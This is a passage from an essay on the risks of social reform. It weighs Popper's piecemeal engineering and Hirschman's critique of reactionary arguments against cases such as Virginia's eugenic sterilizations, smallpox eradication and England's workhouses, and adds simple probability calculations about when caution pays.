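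His account fits China's shortage of girls, which the designers of the one-child policy did not want. It fits Carrie Buck's case less well. Albert Priddy wanted the Virginia act so that he could sterilize patients like her. Better forecasting would not have protected her, because her sterilization was the result he intended.

### Popper's case for small reforms

Planners cannot foresee everything, but they can try to limit the damage from surprises. In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as changing one institution at a time, aiming at a definite evil such as disease or unemployment, comparing the results with what was expected, and adjusting. Popper adds, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, that reformers should avoid reforms so complicated that nobody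 can "disentangle causes and effects".

Popper contrasted this with plans to rebuild a whole society. Such plans require great power, and people who hold it tend to silence critics who could tell them what is going wrong. The plans also take longer than any leader stays in office. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, presents this as a problem of succession, because the next leader may not want to follow the blueprint. Prussia's officials lost control of their sterilization law within a year.

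Tanzania's villages are a clear example of what Popper feared, but Virginia's programme is harder to classify. It covered five institutions, doctors performed one operation at a time, and its supporters arranged a test case first. Strode had learned from earlier mistakes, but only from those that judges had objected to. Although the reform was small for the state, its effect on Carrie Buck was enormous. If officials had later admitted their error, they could have spared the next patient, but they could not have undone Buck's operation.

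Popper's advice gives better protection if planners measure a reform's size by its effect on each person and by whether that person can reverse the effect. Singapore's school priorities meet this standard, because the government could withdraw them the following year, but the sterilization grants from the same policy do not.

Alexander objects that Popper offers a false choice between mending one institution and rebuilding everything. Some problems are so closely connected that a government has to deal with them together. A reformer who accepts only immediate improvements is like a climber who only walks uphill, and who will stop at the top of the nearest hill even if there is a much higher one across the valley.

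The eradication of smallpox gives this objection some support. A country that had eliminated the disease still had to keep vaccinating, in case travellers brought it back. Governments could safely stop only after every country had succeeded, so the full benefit required a plan for the whole world. But a very ambitious aim can be pursued in small steps, as it was here: the campaign's workers carried out thousands of local searches and could correct their methods as they went.

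The Econlib article objects instead that a long series of small repairs can produce a mess. American health care grew this way, with each reform creating problems for the next one to fix. People learn from small steps when feedback is quick and accurate and they have an incentive to respond to it. According to the article, social policy probably doesn't meet these conditions often. Smallpox control did, because new cases soon showed whether it was working, but eugenics didn't, because its promised results were generations away.

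### Hirschman's warning about warnings

Critics of a reform can be as careless as its planners. Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against social reform and found three that recurred: a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect (perversity), change nothing important (futility), or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) points out that a slippery-slope argument is a form of the jeopardy argument.

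Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire but thought it happened much less often than critics said. A side effect usually cancels only part of the benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers less careful, but total deaths are unlikely to rise. Some policies have hardly any such side effects, such as disability benefits for blind people, since nobody will blind themselves to qualify. Governments also repeat and revise most policies, so they have many chances to notice one that is backfiring.

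Believing such a warning can also do harm. Critics of England's Poor Laws argued that relief made people idle and so created more poverty. Parliament responded in 1834 by making the workhouse the only form of help. To discourage people from applying, workhouses separated families and made inmates wear special clothes. This attempt to fix a known fault caused so much misery that the argument behind it had a bad reputation for decades.

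Bayes' rule applies to critics as well as planners. If critics of the same 1,000 schemes warn "it will backfire" for 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 85 per cent of the harmless ones, they warn against 270 harmful schemes and 595 harmless ones. The warning raises the estimated probability of harm only from 30 to 31 per cent, so it is worth about as little as the planner's assurance.

A warning is more useful when it gives a specific mechanism, because someone can check it. Sunstein discusses the claim that automatic enrolment in pension plans can reduce total savings. Suppose half of a firm's workers would choose to save 8 per cent of their pay and the other half nothing, an average of 4 per cent. If the firm enrols everyone at 3 per cent, and nine in ten accept this while the rest save nothing, the average falls to 2.7 per cent. The firm could discover the mistake within months and raise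 the rate. Sunstein concludes that such disputes need more testing and less debate.

Some warnings about eugenics were specific in this way. Alfred Tredgold, for example, estimated how little the British sterilization bill could achieve. Carlos Blacker's "thin end of a wedge" letter shows that fears of a slippery slope can be justified too, but he wrote it after the vote, so MPs could not have known of it.

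### The cost of refusing

In the invented example, a government that rejected all 1,000 schemes would avoid 300 harmful ones and lose 700 harmless ones, many of them useful. Using the test would be better, but the government would still reject 140 harmless schemes. If one of these were a vaccine, people would die without it, and they would be harder to identify than the victims of a bad operation.

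The right level of caution depends on what is at stake. Suppose that every harmless scheme brings the same benefit and every harmful one the same loss. With a 30 per cent risk of harm, an untested scheme is worth trying if the possible loss is less than about 2.3 times the possible benefit (70 ÷ 30). For a scheme that has passed the test, the limit rises to about 9.3 times (560 ÷ 60). On these figures, it would be foolish to demand a test before trying a cheap reform that is easy to reverse. It would also be reckless to go ahead with a scheme that could be catastrophic merely because it had passed the test.

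Such calculations also assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Popper denied this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that pain cannot be outweighed "by another man's pleasure". Virginia's hospital board saved taxpayers money by releasing sterilized patients, but the patients bore the loss. The calculation is easier to defend when the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit, as with most vaccinations.

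An encyclopedia article on Hirschman's 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, quotes his advice to examine the dangers of both action and inaction, and to remember that the worst does not always happen. Stopping a plan can also have unforeseen results. In the mid-twentieth century, the writer Jane Jacobs fought the plans of Robert Moses, a powerful official who was rebuilding much of New York. Bertram (2017), in *Jane Jacobs, the tyranny of experts and Brexit*, thinks that she was largely right, and that the public has real grounds to distrust experts because they have repeatedly overpromised. But he adds that the neighbourhoods she helped save from demolition are now too expensive for the kind of people who lived there at the time.
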